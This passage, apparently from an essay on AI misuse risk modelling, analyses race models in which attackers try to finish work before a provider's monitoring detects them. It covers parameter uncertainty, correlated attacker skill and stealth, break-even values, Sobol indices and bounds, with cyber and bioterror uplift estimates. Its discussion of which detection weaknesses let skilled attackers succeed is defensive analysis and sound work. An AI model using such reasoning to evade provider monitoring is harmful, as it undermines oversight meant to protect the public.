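[1 + λ(C − m)/k]^(−k).

A smaller shape parameter k means more uncertainty. With a mean of 0.2, the expected share of attackers who finish is 0.309 for k = 2 and 0.385 for k = 1. When k = 1, there is a 35 percent chance that more than half of all attackers finish. A provider with that much uncertainty would report about half the risk its beliefs imply if it entered only its best estimate of 0.2.

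The same gap appears in other fields. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) models business losses from downtime and delayed product launches. For one bank, the estimated loss is $359 million using a single value for each input, but $464 million when averaged over uncertain inputs.

Even the shape of an expert's range can change the answer. In two of the nine cyberattack scenarios by Murray and colleagues, the estimated risk with current AI was lower than without any AI. One reason was that the AI models used in place of experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

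A cautious guess would be a rate that the true value is unlikely to fall below. For shape 2, the rate has a 10 percent chance of being below 0.053 per day, and at 0.053 the completion probability is 0.65, more than twice the average of 0.309. A provider that chose a value this cautious for every input would calculate a result far worse than it expects.

If the undetectable fraction and the number of attackers are unrelated to the other inputs, uncertainty about them does not raise the average result. The result changes in proportion to each, so the calculation needs only their averages.

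The conclusions also depend on whether the rate differs between attackers or is the same for all of them but unknown. If half of all attackers face a rate of 0.1 and half face 0.3, about 27 percent of any large group will finish. If all attackers face the same rate, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, either 45 percent or 9 percent will finish. Among ten attackers, the chance that at least one finishes is 96 percent when rates differ and 81 percent when the rate is shared. Lohn finds this effect reassuring, since a defense that stops one attacker tends to stop similar ones. But a shared weakness lets many attackers through at once. More testing can reveal a shared rate, whereas differences between attackers remain however much the provider learns about them.

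### When skilled attackers are also hard to detect

Suppose a skilled 10 percent of attackers need 5 days to finish and face a detection rate of 0.05 per day. If the overall averages stay at 10 days and 0.2 per day, the other attackers need 10.6 days and face a rate of 0.217. Skilled attackers then finish with probability 0.861 and the others with probability 0.157, which gives an overall probability of 0.227.

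The total exceeds 0.202 because attackers differ in speed and stealth, not because the two are linked. If the same advantages were distributed independently, so that most fast attackers were easy to detect and most stealthy ones were slow, the total would be 0.241. An attacker with only one advantage already has a better than even chance, so giving both to the same attacker partly wastes them.

The link between advantages mostly changes which attackers succeed. The skilled tenth of attackers account for 38 percent of successes. If attackers who need only 5 days also do ten times as much harm when they succeed, the expected harm is 35 percent higher than if the advantages were independent. It is also 2.6 times the estimate a provider would get by multiplying the average harm by 0.202.

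Because of the link, improving detection also helps less than the calculation with average inputs predicts. If the provider doubled everyone's detection rate, that calculation would give a completion probability of 0.041. The actual figure would be 0.096, and skilled attackers would account for 77 percent of successes. After that, another general improvement would help little, and the provider should look for what helps skilled attackers avoid detection.

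In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to model such links. A modeler can add the attacker's skill as a common cause of several steps, or use a copula, a function that sets how strongly quantities move together without changing their individual distributions. They omit copulas from their own cyber models for simplicity. They also omit the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

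The effect of that omission could be large. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The baseline estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising the share of science graduates who could make such a virus from 1 to 10 percent increases the estimate to somewhat under 10,000. Raising the share who would try it to one in a million, with no other change, increases the estimate to somewhat under 33,000. Making both changes increases it to more than 100,000. Changing one input at a time would miss most of that combined increase, and an AI model that made the work easier might well change both inputs.

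### How wrong an input can be before the decision changes

A decision-maker often needs to know only which side of a limit the risk is on. A break-even value is the value of an input at which the decision would change. Suppose a provider wants to stop 95 percent of attempts and has raised its detection rate to 0.5 per day, which gives a completion probability of 0.018. If only one input is wrong, the provider still meets its target as long as:

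| Input | Assumed | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.5 per day | At least 0.37 per day |
| Work needed | 10 days | At least 8 days |
| Enforcement delay | 2 days | At most 4 days |
| Undetectable fraction | 0 | At most 3.2 percent |

The provider can check the delay in its own records. To rule out an undetectable fraction above 3.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, it would need to run 92 realistic test attacks and detect all of them. The table therefore draws attention to this fraction, which the original calculation did not include.

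Each break-even value assumes that the other inputs are correct, so the provider can miss its target even when every input is within its limit. For example, if the attackers need 9 days, the delay is 3 days and 2 percent are undetectable, the completion probability is 0.069, which is above the target.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. To keep this below a limit of $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its public level. The harm estimate scales with worldwide cybercrime damage, which the researchers put at $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, public access would add about $13.6 billion, which is still above the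 limit. If access is limited to trusted customers, the expected harm is below the limit at the central value but above it near the top of the range.

The researchers use a very uncertain model well, because they make strong claims only where the answer stays the same across the range. But the range covers only one input. They also assumed the effects of AI on the number and success of attacks, and if those were 14 times too high, public access would fall below the limit at the low end of the range.

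*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for Bayesian networks. Analysts would vary the probabilities at the start of the network to see which ones affect the final risk most, then set intermediate limits on those. A provider could, for example, set a maximum review time and act when reviews exceed it, long before the completion probability reaches its own limit.

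### Which uncertainty matters most

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of that input. The total index also counts the variance from the input's interactions with others. A large gap between the two means that the effect of the input depends heavily on the rest.

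Suppose the detection rate, the work and the delay in the running example may each be half or double the assumed value, with equal probability and independently. The completion probability then averages 0.350 across the eight combinations, and the indices are:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Detection rate | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Enforcement delay | 0.09 | 0.16 |

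The days of work an attacker needs account for four times as much of the variance as the detection rate, although the two looked about equally important when each was changed alone. With a 2-day delay, increasing the work from 5 to 20 days increases the time in which an alarm can still be timely from 3 to 18 days, a factor of six, whereas the detection rate changes only by a factor of four. This provider should study how long attackers need before it refines its estimate of the detection rate.

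The ranking of the parameters depends on the range assumed for each. If tests had narrowed the work to 9 or 11 days, the detection rate would account for 90 percent of the variance and the work for 3 percent. The indices therefore show where better data would help most, but not which safeguard to adopt. They also don't show whether better data would change the decision, since a result can vary widely and still always exceed the limit.

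*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs depend on each other. In *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organizations use AI, one input has a first-order index of 0.69 but a total index of 0.48, which is impossible for independent inputs. The paper attributes this to a moderate correlation of −0.30 with another input. A race model would have the same problem if skilled attackers are both fast and hard to detect.

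For their cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues use a different measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole distribution of the result before and after fixing one input. All four factors in their model contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk, so one excellent study of jailbreaks would leave most of that uncertainty.

### Simulations and worst-case bounds

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. It gives a decision-maker the probability that the risk exceeds a limit, which break-even values and Sobol indices cannot provide, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the input ranges. Righetti estimates a 1 percent yearly chance of an epidemic if AI passes two capability thresholds, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent. The uncertainty also grows as more assumptions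 are combined. The reviewers' typical ranges spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths.

In Murray and colleagues' method, each run draws one set of parameters and calculates the average damage, so the range of results reflects uncertainty about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. A two-level simulation would separate the two by drawing many sets of parameters and simulating many years for each set. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension and warn that their method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm.

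A provider that doesn't know how working times and detection times depend on each other can still calculate bounds on the completion probability. In the earlier group, half of the attackers need 5 days and half need 15, with a detection rate of 0.2 per day and a 2-day delay. Every attacker who stays undetected for 13 days finishes, and every attacker detected within 3 days fails, so the completion probability is between 0.074 and 0.549. It is 0.312 if the two times are independent, but separate data on each are consistent with any value in that range.

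Bounds this wide are occasionally enough to base a decision on. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at most the sum of the individual chances. If a provider expects ten attempts and can show that each has at most a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that any succeeds is at most 10 percent, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Knowing the correlation between attempts may not narrow the bounds on the chance of at least one success much. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* derives these bounds from the average success chance and the correlation between pairs of attempts. For ten attempts with an average chance of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.1, the bounds are 37 and 100 percent.

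### The dispute over rough numbers

Many of the people who build these models defend them as a way to find out where they disagree. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas flat losses would count against a forecast of ten times more damage. In their own comparison on one ransomware scenario, the AI models' estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A debate about whether the risk was "high" might not have revealed the agreement on most of the steps.

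The critics' case is strongest where data are scarce. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on laboratory skill make it hard to measure AI uplift rigorously or set credible baselines. Many were still confident that people could meaningfully reduce the risk. Righetti notes that researchers have used similar models of nuclear terrorism to reach very different conclusions, and that many specialists favor combining rough numbers with qualitative judgment.

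Agreement between forecasters may not be strong support for the estimates either. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates, and their median ranges mostly matched the original ones. But they had read a draft of the reasoning first, and for some inputs, individual reviewers' 90 percent ranges did not overlap. The similar medians could make a reader more confident in the estimates than the reviewers were.

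Tuning is the more serious problem when the developer who wants to release a model also chooses the inputs. In the running example, a detection rate of 0.25 per day, 12 days of work and a 1-day delay give a completion probability of 6 percent. A rate of 0.15 per day, 8 days of work and a 3-day delay give 47 percent. A developer with little data could defend either set. It should fix its inputs and its limit before calculating the result, and let outsiders try other values, as Righetti's online calculator does.

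Rankings of safeguards can be more reliable than the parameter estimates behind them. With a fixed working time, doubling the detection rate reduces the completion probability more than eliminating the delay does if the job takes more than twice as long as the delay. This is true for any detection rate, so a provider facing 10-day jobs and a 2-day delay could choose to double its detection rate rather than eliminate the delay, even without knowing its current rate.

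But the ranking can still depend on the form of the model. If working times are exponential with the same 10-day average, doubling the detection rate lowers the completion probability to 0.345, while eliminating the delay lowers it to 0.333, so eliminating the delay is slightly better. A provider would have to try another distribution of working times to discover this, because varying the detection rate in the fixed-time model would not reveal it over any range.
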